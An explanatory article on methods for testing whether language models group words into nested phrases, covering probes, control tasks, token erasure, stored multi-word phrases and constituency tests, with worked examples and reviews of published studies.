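# How to test whether language models form hierarchical chunks

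## What a hierarchical chunk is and what would show that a model has one

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by picking one continuation after another. Developers train it on raw text and give it no grammar, but its output follows rules that linguists usually state in terms of words grouped into phrases, and phrases grouped into larger phrases. The model might form such groups internally, or it might produce the same output from what it has learned about single words and about which words tend to occur together.

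Both routes can produce good sentences, so the output alone rarely shows which one a model used. Most of the tests therefore examine the model's internal computation.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" may become three tokens). It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), this starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small network transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

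Researchers can't interpret a hidden state just by looking at it, so they use probes. A probe is a measuring procedure, usually a small trained model, that reads a property from hidden states. For example, to test whether layer 12 encodes parts of speech, a researcher collects the layer-12 states of several thousand words and labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on most of the words and checks its predictions on the rest. If the predictions are accurate, the layer carries the information in some form.

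Probes usually succeed. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers, the design behind most current language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers suspect that publication bias accounts for part of that figure, and they warn that decoding a feature does not show that the model uses it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* argues that different texts lead to different hidden states. If so, the last state determines the whole text, and with it any syntactic structure that a grammarian could work out from the text. A sufficiently powerful probe could then work out that structure itself. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how simple the successful probe is and how well it could have done without any grouping in the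 states.

### What a left-to-right model cannot encode yet

Most models that generate text work from left to right, using a mask in the attention mechanism to stop each token from attending to later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) states formally that the output at position *i* depends only on the tokens x₁ to xᵢ. The hidden state at position *i* also depends only on those tokens, so changing token *i* + 1 does not affect it.

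"Of the best" is a complete phrase in "He is one of the best." but only part of one in "He is one of the best dancers." The sentences are identical up to "best", so in a model that processes text strictly left to right, the hidden states at "best" are also identical at every layer. No probe can tell from those states whether the phrase has ended, because that depends on whether the next token is a full stop or "dancers". At most, a probe can recover a prediction that the phrase might end there.

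For the same reason, the state at "of", where the phrase starts, cannot contain "best", although it may contain a prediction of it. Information about a whole phrase can be complete only at or after its last word, so a tester who looks for it at the first word will get a false negative or measure the model's predictions instead.

BERT, an older, widely studied model, has no such restriction. It processes all the tokens of a sentence at once, as *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, so the state at "best" can differ between the two sentences. A boundary that a probe finds in BERT at the last word of a phrase may therefore be impossible to find at the same word in a current text generator. This matters because BERT and its variants supply 58% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, and only 28% of the studies looked at left-to-right models alone.

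### Three meanings of "chunk"

Psychologists took up the word "chunk" after George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory. Eight digits such as 12101946 are hard to remember, but they become easy when grouped into a date as 12, 10 and 1946. A chunk here is a unit of memory, and what counts as one depends on what the person already knows. Lo, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Periodic fluctuations in reading times reflect multi-word-chunking*, apply the idea to language, arguing that memory fades so fast that people have to recode words into multi-word chunks before they lose them. Henke, Maess and Meyer (2026), in *How Low-Frequency Neural Activity Structures Language in Time*, put the window for such grouping at two to three seconds. This pressure may not apply to a transformer, which can attend to any earlier token within its context, so the human need for chunks is weak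 evidence that models have them.

In computational linguistics, chunking (or shallow parsing) means dividing a sentence into pieces that do not overlap or nest inside one another: [The children] [found] [an old map].

Grammarians use a richer notion, constituent structure, which *Syntax* defines as the grouping of elements together to the exclusion of others. These groups can sit inside each other, as in [[The children] [found [an [old map]]]]. The evidence for them comes largely from their distribution. For example, *Syntax* notes that "she" and "David and Anson's sleepy cat" can appear in many of the same places, although one is a single word and the other is five.

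A chunk is a group of neighbouring words that a system represents or handles as one unit. A constituent is a chunk that is also a grammatical unit, such as a noun phrase, and that can sit inside a larger one. In a hierarchical structure, units are nested inside larger units rather than arranged in a flat row. A hierarchical chunk is a chunk that contains another chunk or sits inside one.

### How linguists decide what is a constituent

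Linguists test this by manipulating the sentence and checking whether the candidate string behaves as a unit. Here are three of their tests applied to "The children found an old map".

| String | Replace it with a short form | Use it as an answer | Put it in "It was ... that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an old map | The children found it. | What did they find? An old map. | It was an old map that the children found. |
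| the children | They found an old map. | Who found it? The children. | It was the children that found an old map. |
| found an old map | The children did so. | What did they do? Found an old map. | fails |
| found an | fails | fails | fails |
| children found an | fails | fails | fails |

The tests do not always give the same result, as the third row shows. Another popular test, joining strings with "and", accepts far too many strings as constituents. "The children found, and their teacher lost, an old map" is acceptable English, so the test would count "the children found" as a constituent, though it is not one in most theories.

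Theories also disagree about which groups of words are constituents. Phrase structure grammar treats "found an old map" as a constituent. Dependency grammar, which links each word directly to the word it depends on, does not. Both "children" and "map" depend on "found", so a complete unit headed by "found" has to include both. When a study reports that a model's groupings match the correct tree, it has therefore compared them with one theory's analysis.

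### Four claims, from weak to strong

Someone who says that a model has hierarchical chunks may be making any of four claims.

The most modest claim is that the model has stored multi-word units, which are familiar word sequences with their own representations beyond what their words contribute. "Kick the bucket" is the usual candidate, because its meaning does not follow from the meanings of its words. To support the claim, a tester has to show that the model's state after the last word contains something that the separate words and their ordinary combination do not predict, and that the state after an equally long but unfamiliar sequence lacks it. The sequence does not have to be a grammatical constituent, so a model could store "in the middle of the" as a unit.

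A broader claim is that the model encodes phrase boundaries in new sentences as well as in stock phrases. A probe would support this claim if, on sentences it was not trained on, it located phrase boundaries more accurately than a probe given only the words' identities and positions. This comparison is essential because "the" opens a noun phrase so often in English that a probe can locate many boundaries from that word alone.

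Finding a chunk's outer boundaries doesn't show that a model represents the chunks nested inside it. A flat chunker treats "second blue ball" as one chunk, but the phrase's meaning depends on its inner structure, [second [blue ball]]. A tester therefore needs pairs of structures that have the same outer boundaries but differ inside. A test should also measure generalisation. *Hierarchical Structure in Sequence Processing* describes the standard for experiments with people, which is that participants should extend the pattern to sequences of new lengths and reject carefully chosen foils made of the same words. For example, someone who has grasped the structure of "the girl who fed the boy chased the dog" accepts "the dog who fed the girl chased the boy" and rejects "the dog fed chased the boy the girl".

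The strongest claim is that the model uses the nesting. To support it, a tester has to intervene by changing the part of the hidden state that seems to carry the structure and checking that behaviour changes as the structure predicts. One such intervention is ablation, which removes a component or direction from the activations. Graichen and colleagues describe another, by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024), who found the components that handle subject-verb agreement in the model Gemma 2B. Pushing the activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones flipped the number of the predicted verb. This is evidence that the model uses grammatical number, but not that it uses nesting. Only 19% of the studies in the review use interventions. Behaviour without intervention can also suggest that a model uses nesting. In a 2025 study presented in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*,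 people and models told to infer which words to delete from a sentence tended to delete whole constituents.

Only the last of these claims depends on the one before it, since a model cannot use nesting that it does not encode. The others can be true separately. A model might encode boundaries without storing any phrases, or store thousands of phrases without encoding any nesting.

### Three explanations for one signal

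A measurement that rises and falls in step with phrases or sentences does not by itself show that a system groups words. Neuroscientists debated this first, about the brain. In *Low-frequency neural activity reflects rule-based chunking during speech listening*, Jin, Lu and Ding (2020) use the sentence "new plans gave hope" to lay out the alternative explanations. In the experiments under dispute, people heard a stream of such sentences, all in the order adjective, noun, verb, noun.

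One explanation for a response that repeats with each four-word sentence is that the system responds to properties of single words. Each sentence has exactly one verb, so anything that reacts to verbs will react once per sentence. Another explanation is that the system responds to how closely neighbouring words are related. The brain responds less to a word when it is related in meaning to the ones before it, and words within a sentence are generally more closely related than words on either side of a sentence break. The response will then be largest at the start of each sentence. The remaining explanation is that the system groups the four words into a unit.

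To illustrate the difficulty, suppose "new plans gave hope" is followed by "old dogs need sleep" in the middle of a long stream. Suppose also that a word's relatedness to the preceding word is 0.6 within a sentence and 0.1 across a break (both figures are invented), and that the response to the word is 1 minus its relatedness.

| | new | plans | gave | hope | old | dogs | need | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
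| Reacts to verbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reacts to weak relatedness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Marks the end of a four-word unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows repeat every four words. A researcher who measures only how often the signal repeats cannot tell them apart.

For language models, the first two rows are examples of a lexical shortcut, which is success on a structure test that comes from properties of single words or associations between words, with no grouping represented. Models can easily use such shortcuts because a word's starting vector already contains much information about its part of speech and meaning. A system could also produce the same rhythm just by counting to four, since every sentence in the stream has four words. That would be a position cue, which is success that comes from where words stand or how far apart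 they are, again with no grouping represented.

Jin and colleagues point out that the three explanations do not exclude each other. A system has to encode word properties before it can relate words or group them, so finding a lexical response does not rule out grouping. Grouping adds flexibility, because the same words can be grouped in different ways. For example, "sent her kids story books" can mean that someone sent story books to her kids, or that someone sent her some story books for kids. The words and their relatedness are the same in both readings, so only an account with groups predicts a difference between them. In their brain experiment, Jin and colleagues therefore changed the grouping while keeping the words the same.

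### Chunks that grammar does not recognise

The units worth looking for have so far mostly been constituents, but a study of human readers and speakers gives a reason to look for other sequences too. Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen published "Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language" in January 2026, and they explain the work in *Are Trees Real?*, an episode of the podcast Because Language. They used priming, in which encountering one item speeds up the processing of a later one, probably because the two share something in the mind. Psychologists had long used priming between sentences with the same structure as evidence for constituents. Nielsen and Christiansen tested whether sequences that are not constituents also show priming.

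Participants saw three words at a time, either a sequence such as "wondered if you" or a random string, and decided whether the words could occur together in an English sentence. They responded faster to "wondered if you" when the item just before it had the same sequence of word classes but no word in common, such as "knew that she", than when it had a different sequence, such as "example of an". The first two of the study's four experiments had 40 undergraduates each, and the other two had 200 online participants each. According to SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years?* (2026), eye-tracking data and an analysis of phone conversations also showed priming.

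An earlier conference paper, *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?* (Nielsen and Christiansen, 2023), measured the size of the effect in 40 people and then in another 57. The first group took an average of 849 milliseconds to respond after a matching sequence and 881 after an unrelated one, a difference of 32. In the second group the difference was 31 milliseconds, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. The second experiment also tested sequences with the same word classes in reverse order, and people responded 58 milliseconds more slowly after these than after matching ones. So the order of the classes matters, and priming of each word class separately cannot explain the result. This doesn't quite show that people treat the three words as one unit, because a matching sequence also repeats two overlapping pairs (pronoun then verb, verb then determiner), while a reversed one repeats neither.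 Priming of these pairs might be enough to explain the result.

One of the researchers' supposed non-constituents, "of the best", is sometimes a constituent, as the two sentences about dancers showed. They later searched a large corpus for sequences that are almost never constituents, such as those ending in "in the". They also tested the objection that people silently complete a fragment into a proper phrase. If so, the complete phrase "live in a car" should prime better than the fragment "live in a", but it did not. In another experiment, constituents and non-constituents produced comparable priming.

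Christiansen suspects that people have no trees in their heads, though he calls this a hypothesis. Nielsen says in the podcast that their data cannot show there are no trees, only that there is more than trees. Nielsen seems right, because the case for hierarchy in people rests on other evidence, which these results don't refute. Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, found that people interpret phrases like "second blue ball" by their hierarchical structure rather than by linear order. In a row of one red ball and then two blue ones, a linear reading picks the second ball, which happens to be blue, while the hierarchical reading picks the third ball, the second of the blue ones. Brennan and Hale (2019), in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, recorded brain activity from people listening to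 an audiobook. Predictions from hierarchical structure matched that activity beyond what sequential predictions could explain.

Some priming studies also provide evidence for hierarchical structure, and Nielsen and Christiansen cite them as evidence against their own view. Scheepers (2003) primed the choice between two ways of attaching a relative clause. In a phrase like "the friend of the teacher who lived abroad", either the friend or the teacher may have lived abroad. The sequence of word classes is the same in both readings, so it cannot explain the priming. Reitter and Keller (2007) found that speakers in phone conversations were less likely to repeat pairs of word classes that cross a phrase boundary than pairs within a phrase.

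The evidence for hierarchy is mixed. *Insensitivity of the Human Sentence-Processing System to Hierarchical Structure* found that hierarchical models predicted reading times no better than sequential ones. People may well use both kinds of structure, depending on the task.

A test that looks only for constituents handles flat chunks badly. The eight words of "It was in the middle of the room" contain 28 strings of two or more neighbouring words. A phrase structure analysis that always splits a unit in two makes 7 of them constituents, from "the room" up to the whole sentence. A probe trained to separate constituents from everything else has to treat the other 21 as equally wrong, so it groups "in the middle of the", a sequence that English speakers use all the time, with "was in". If the model handled the familiar sequence as a unit, the probe would count this as an error or fail to detect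 it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a model with grammar when it has only learned frequent pairs of words, since "the room" is both a frequent pair and a constituent. A fair test therefore includes frequent strings that are not constituents and rare strings that are.

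## Testing whether a familiar phrase is stored as one unit

The minimal claim about chunks is that a model stores some familiar word sequences as units. "Pick up" appears often enough in training data that a model could have learned a representation of the whole phrase, but it could also build the phrase from "pick" and "up" each time.

### Comparing a phrase with its parts

To test whether a model stores a familiar phrase as one unit, a researcher first collects phrases that vary in frequency and predictability. Frequency is how often a phrase occurs in the training text. Predictability is how likely its last word is, given the words before it. A phrase can be high in one and low in the other, as in these invented counts.

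| Phrase | Count of the verb | Count of the verb with "up" | Log frequency of the phrase | Log odds of "up" after the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up | 1,000 | 400 | 5.99 | −0.41 |
| go up | 50,000 | 400 | 5.99 | −4.82 |
| conjure up | 50 | 20 | 3.00 | −0.41 |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the verb's count with "up" to its count without "up". For "pick", this is log(400/600). "Pick up" and "go up" are equally frequent here, but "up" is far more predictable after "pick".

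The researcher then runs sentences containing the phrases through the model and takes the hidden state at each phrase's last token, because a left-to-right model hasn't processed the whole phrase before then. Finally, the researcher predicts that state from the phrase's parts and measures the error. The error should be larger for a stored phrase than for an equally long phrase that rarely appears in the training data.

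A good prediction is hard to find. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, predicted the vector of a phrase from the vectors of its parts with some accuracy, using an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). They expected larger errors on phrases that people judge to mean more than their parts, but largely found no such relation, so a large error is weak evidence that a phrase is an idiom.

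Words split into pieces show ordinary composition more clearly, because a researcher can compare the combined vector of the pieces with the vector of the intact word. For example, "limit" can enter a model as one token or as "li" and "mit". Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, fed 3,432 words and their pieces separately to six models and added the vectors of each word's two pieces. They used 2,745 of the words to fit a rotation that aligned the sums with the whole-word vectors. For the remaining 687, they checked whether the whole-word vector nearest to the rotated sum belonged to the right word.

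Adding the pieces worked better than multiplying or subtracting them. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the match stayed good through the later layers, while in Llama 3 and 3.1 it almost disappeared after the starting vectors. In all six models, words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", matched better than roots such as "limit".

If adding the parts fails for nearly every word in a model, as in the Llama result, its failure on "kick the bucket" is no evidence that the phrase is stored as one unit. The method first has to succeed on phrases that the model presumably composes. When Peng and colleagues fed both pieces of a word to Llama together, the match became good in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because by then the second piece's state can contain information about the first, and so perhaps about the whole word.

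### Token erasure

Another sign that a phrase is stored as one unit is that its individual tokens become harder to decode from the model's hidden states once the unit has formed. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe used a token's hidden state at one layer to predict either that token or a neighbour, up to three places before it or one place after.

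For most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens well into the network. Their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars" and at the last token of a word that the tokenizer had split, such as "intermittent". It fell much less at the first and middle tokens of names. The researchers also checked that the drop was not due to the probes being trained on fewer names.

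They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of *n* tokens. For each token in the sequence, they measured how much the probes' probability for each of the two preceding tokens dropped from layer 1 to layer 9. They added the drops for preceding tokens inside the sequence and subtracted the drops for those outside it. They then added the drop for the last token's own identity and divided the total by 2*n* + 1, the number of drops. Here is the calculation for "Star Wars" in "the movie Star Wars", with invented drops and each word treated as one token.

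| State | Token to identify | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wars | Star | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Wars | movie | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Star | movie | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Star | the | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The total is 1.3, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.26.

The score finds few real units. Feucht and colleagues used it to cut 500 Wikipedia articles into segments and listed the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once. For Llama 2, 44.9% of about 1,800 sequences were names or words split into several tokens, but the list contained only 1.6% of the split words and 1.6% of the names in the articles. For Llama 3, about 5% of some 900 sequences were words or names. High-scoring sequences include "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic", but also "the Park" and, for Llama 3, "game goes in extra time, if the scored".

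Some sequences counted as errors, such as "gold medalists", may be real units, since nobody has a list of what the model treats as one. The published formula also counts changes other than erasure. Erasure inside a two-token sequence can contribute at most 0.4 to the score, but "storm", which is two tokens in Llama 2, scored 0.716. The rest must come from tokens outside the sequence becoming easier to read.

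Erasure also shows only that these linear probes can no longer read the information, which may still be present. The experiment tested known names, so it doesn't show whether the last token of an invented town's name would have the same drop. If it did, erasure would mark the end of a name or word, whether or not it was familiar.

### An inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for a single representation that the model builds in place of a word's separate tokens. They collected 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among the words so that first tokens stayed first and last tokens stayed last. They then classified the hidden state at each item's last token by comparing it with its four nearest neighbours. This distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy, compared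 with only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words.

The researchers conclude that the model recognises whole words and does more than register which tokens often occur together. The second-to-last token is a weak control for this, because its state is computed from fewer of the word's tokens. In a three-token word, that state includes information from one pair of adjacent tokens, while the last token's state includes information from two.

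Kaplan and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They took the hidden state of a multi-token word's last token and inserted it as a single input vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as an input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked. They take this as a hint that the model's inner lexicon, its stock of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary, does not cover every word.

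Kaplan and colleagues also found that the small network in each layer usually contributes the word's meaning before the full word appears in the hidden state, which they describe as retrieval from the lexicon. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, dispute that this is a discrete look-up. They split words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token and measured how closely the late hidden state matched that of the intact word. As they increased the strength of the small network's output in layer 1, the match rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength, whereas retrieving a discrete entry should have produced a jump. The two accounts may be more similar than they sound, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and say it combines several vectors for each word.

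Busigin and Pinter also compared split words with ordinary phrases. Llama 2 handles "poor" well when it is split into "po" and "or", but not "error" when it is split into "err" and "or". They copied the output of layer 1's attention at "or" from the first run into the second, which moved the late-layer state towards "poor". Over many such pairs, the copy closed 50.8% of the gap between the failed and the successful word, compared with 6.2% for pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". So the early step that joins pieces into words has much less effect on ordinary word sequences. We don't yet know where "pick up" would fall between the two.

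Their examples also show how tokenization can mislead a researcher. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions nearly match those for the intact word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". Whether the word appears to be stored as one unit therefore depends on the split. Comparing phrases that are split differently can produce a false difference in the same way, so a fair comparison keeps the last token identical.

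### Idioms

Idioms such as "kick the bucket" seem the natural place to look for stored phrases. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B processes eight common idioms and found that most of the relevant computation happened in early layers and at the final tokens, much as it does for words split into several tokens. Some attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, helped process several of the idioms. The study found no single direction in the activations that marked a phrase as an idiom.

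*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) switched off attention heads one at a time at the words of an idiom. Removing certain heads made the figurative reading less likely and the literal reading more likely. The literal meaning was evidently still available, so storing a phrase does not stop a model from also composing its meaning from the individual words. This makes testing for storage harder, because the model's state at the last word may contain both meanings.

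### Frequent phrases with regular meanings

Some linguists hold that people store any phrase they use often enough, even one they could easily compose from its words. Such phrases are more interesting test cases than idioms. In a 2009 listening experiment led by Vsevolod Kapatsinski, people noticed the word "up" faster in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, but were slower again in the most frequent ones, possibly because they had begun to hear those phrases as single units.

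Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) tested models for a similar effect in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*. They trained a classifier to distinguish 1,000 hidden states of "up" as a preposition from 1,000 states of other words in the same sentences. Then they applied it to "up" after verbs, using 4,081 different phrases for OLMo-3 7B and 1,039 for three small models. The small models were trained on 150 million tokens, which is less language than a student has heard. If a phrase has its own representation, the classifier should rate its "up" as less like the preposition. The table gives the classifier's score, in log odds, at the final layer.

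| Model | Score for an average phrase | Change per standard deviation of frequency | Change per standard deviation of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 |
| BabyLM 125M | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| BabyLM 350M | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 |

All the changes are negative, as storage predicts, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, but they are graded and fairly small in practical terms. In OLMo-3, the classifier assigns "up" a probability of 99.97% for an average phrase and about 98.9% for a phrase one standard deviation higher on both measures, so the word is still detectable.

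An effect of frequency can easily be mistaken for fusion here. In the table of invented counts, "up" is equally predictable in "pick up" and "conjure up". "Pick up" is 20 times as frequent, but so is "pick", and the model's state at "up" may simply differ after common verbs. The signs of the effects help to separate these explanations. At a fixed predictability, a more frequent phrase has a more common verb, while at a fixed phrase frequency, a more predictable "up" means a rarer verb. If only verb frequency mattered, the effects in the two columns would therefore have opposite signs. Both are negative, so the frequency of the phrase itself seems to matter.

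Another possibility is that the classifier responds to grammar. "Up" is a preposition in "walk up the hill" but a particle in "pick up the phone", where it can also follow the noun ("pick the phone up"). If frequent and predictable phrases contain more particles, their scores will fall even if the model doesn't store them as units. Houghton and colleagues addressed a related worry, about differences in meaning, by adding words such as "cup" and "puppy" to the classifier's examples of "up". The frequency effect held in all four models. The predictability effect held in OLMo-3 and the 350M model, disappeared in the 125M model and reversed in the 1.3B model. The 1.3B model's results therefore match the pattern that verb frequency alone would produce. The grammatical explanation remains possible because neither classifier was trained on particles.

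The study avoids tokenizer artefacts in the text models because "up" is the same token in every phrase. A version with Whisper, a speech recognition model, found both effects in the decoder, which writes the text, even after allowing for how long speakers took to say "up". Neither effect was clear in the encoder, which processes the sound.

The hardest problem is telling a stored phrase apart from the effect of context. The researchers argue that if models composed these phrases, "up" would have the same representation everywhere. But in a transformer, the state at "up" changes with the verb even in a phrase the model has never seen, so some of what looks like a stored phrase may be information carried over from the verb.

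### Ruling out context

In *Everyone Was Right* (October 2026), Houghton, Zhou and colleagues offer a way to measure that carry-over, although they tested single words and not phrases. They asked whether the representation of "walk" as a verb contains anything beyond what "walk" contributes in general and what verbs have in common. They averaged the hidden states of each word in each class and split every average into four parts: an overall mean, an effect of the word, an effect of the class and a remainder specific to the combination.

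For example, suppose each average is a single number, and "walk" averages 1 as a noun and 5 as a verb, while "run" averages 3 and 11. The overall mean is 5. "Walk" averages 3 across its two uses, which is 2 below the mean, and verbs average 8, which is 3 above it. Adding both differences to the mean gives an expected value of 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 5, so the remainder is −1.

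The researchers measured 78 words that occur as both noun and verb and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, in six models. To avoid counting random variation between contexts as part of the remainder, they split the occurrences of each word in half and counted only what was consistent across both halves. The remainder was close to zero before the first layer. At the deepest layer, it made up 10 to 25% of the structure for nouns and verbs and 5 to 9% for subjects and objects. The word's general effect was always the largest part, so the representations are both abstract and specific to combinations.

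"Walk" follows "the" more often as a noun and "to" more often as a verb, so the remainder could still have come from the preceding words. To check, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the state at one word from the state at the word before it, leaving out the words under study. They then applied the map to the states just before "walk" and the other test words to compute the remainder that context alone would produce. This predicted remainder matched only 8 to 21% of the real one at the deepest layer, and using a nonlinear map changed the figure by at most 3 percentage points. The match could be higher at earlier layers, up to 44% in the small models a quarter of the way through.

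This rules out context that carries over in the same way whatever the next word is. It doesn't show that the model has stored "walk as a verb", because the model might compute the remainder on the spot from the word and its context together. The study's experiments with artificial languages make that a serious possibility. Small nonlinear networks learned languages in which the word and the class added up, with nothing specific to any combination. A tiny remainder still appeared in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. A purely linear network can't produce a remainder from such a language.

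The method would suit phrases well. A researcher could cross verbs with particles ("pick up", "pick out", "go up", "go out") and measure what remains of each combination after accounting for its verb and its particle. This remainder would support storage as one unit only if it grew with the frequency of the phrase, since a network can produce some remainder for any combination.

### Storage without nesting

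Even a perfect result on these tests would show only that the model stores the phrase as a unit, not that the unit contains smaller groups. A program that kept a table of every frequent sequence up to five words long, with one vector for each, would pass all of them. The table would have entries for "in the middle of the" and "the old man", but the second entry wouldn't show that "old man" forms a group within the phrase. If information about the individual words fades from the unit's representation, as token erasure suggests, the inner grouping may also become harder to find.

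A phrase stored as one unit can still be part of a larger group. For example, a model may treat "North Dakota" as one unit inside "the governor of North Dakota". To show this nesting, a researcher also has to find evidence that the model groups the larger phrase and has not simply memorised it.

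## Reading phrase boundaries and labels with a trained classifier

Stored phrases don't help a model with phrases it has never seen. To test whether a model also groups the words of new sentences, researchers train a probe to predict where phrases begin and end, then test the probe on sentences that were not in its training data.

### Labelling the words

The procedure starts with a treebank, a collection of texts for which linguists have drawn the syntax trees. The researcher turns each tree into a row of labels, one per word. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used the Penn Treebank of English and four labels: B for the beginning of a phrase, I for a word inside it, E for its end and S for a phrase of a single word. Most words belong to several phrases, so each label refers to the shortest phrase that contains the word. A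 more detailed version of the labels also includes the type of phrase.

| Word | Shortest phrase | Simple label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The children | B | B, noun phrase |
| children | The children | E | E, noun phrase |
| found | found an old map | B | B, verb phrase |
| an | an old map | B | B, noun phrase |
| old | an old map | I | I, noun phrase |
| map | an old map | E | E, noun phrase |

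"Map" closes the noun phrase, the verb phrase and the sentence, but its label records only the end of the noun phrase. "Found" opens a verb phrase that no label closes. This is typical of the training data, where 13.8% of words begin a verb phrase under this scheme and only 0.07% end one. A perfect score would therefore show that the model marks the edges of the smallest phrases, but would show very little about nesting.

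To cover larger units, Arps and colleagues also labelled pairs of words with the type of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest constituent that contains both. This is a noun phrase for "old" and "map", a verb phrase for "found" and "map", and the whole sentence for "children" and "map".

The choice of treebank matters because only 54% of the constituents in the Penn Treebank are also units in dependency trees of the same sentences, according to a count by Arps and colleagues.

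### From hidden states to a score

Next, the researcher runs the sentences through the model and saves each word's hidden state at every layer. When the tokenizer split a word, Arps and colleagues averaged the vectors of its tokens, though in a left-to-right model the last token's state may be a better choice. For pairs of words, they joined the two vectors end to end. Averaging them instead lowered accuracy on the common ancestor from 84.4% to 63.9%.

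The researcher then trains a classifier on the labelled states, usually one per layer, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. For the chunk labels, Arps and colleagues trained on 10,000 sentences and tested on 2,500.

A probe's raw accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. About half of the words in that test were B, so a probe that always answered B would score around 50%. A probe can also use a word's position, because with punctuation removed, the first word of a sentence can only be B or S, and the last word can only be E or S. A fair comparison therefore includes probes that see only the word, only its position, or both.

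In a left-to-right model, the state at a phrase's last word cannot show whether the phrase has ended, as with "of the best". The researcher should either read the E label from the state one word later or accept an accuracy ceiling below 100%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out sentences consist mostly of words that the probe has already seen, so a probe can do well by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to construct one. The researcher draws a random label for each word in the vocabulary and relabels the whole corpus, so "old" might become E wherever it appears. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real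 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 800 of which also occur in the training sentences, and the control task has four equally likely labels (all figures are invented). A nonlinear probe that memorises every training word labels those 800 correctly and gets a quarter of the other 200 right by chance, for a total of 850. A linear probe that memorises only 400 of the 800 gets a quarter of the remaining 600 right by chance, for a total of 550.

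| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Linear | 93% | 55% | 38 points |

The linear probe's 93% is better evidence than the nonlinear probe's higher score. The nonlinear result still provides some evidence, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe detected the structure or relied on something else.

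High selectivity does not show that a model represents chunks, because the probe may rely on a lexical shortcut. Suppose a probe has learned only that nouns tend to end phrases. It will correctly label nouns it has never seen, because the model gives nouns similar vectors. This knowledge does not help on the control task, where the labels of nouns are random. The probe's selectivity will therefore be high, even though it uses only the class of a single word. A control task guards against memorisation by the probe, but the comparison with a word-only probe is still necessary.

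Critics have also objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that in such a task "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. The best solution is pure memorisation, so the task does not look much like language. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results pointed to the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, since hidden states contain a word's identity, which is all a control task requires.

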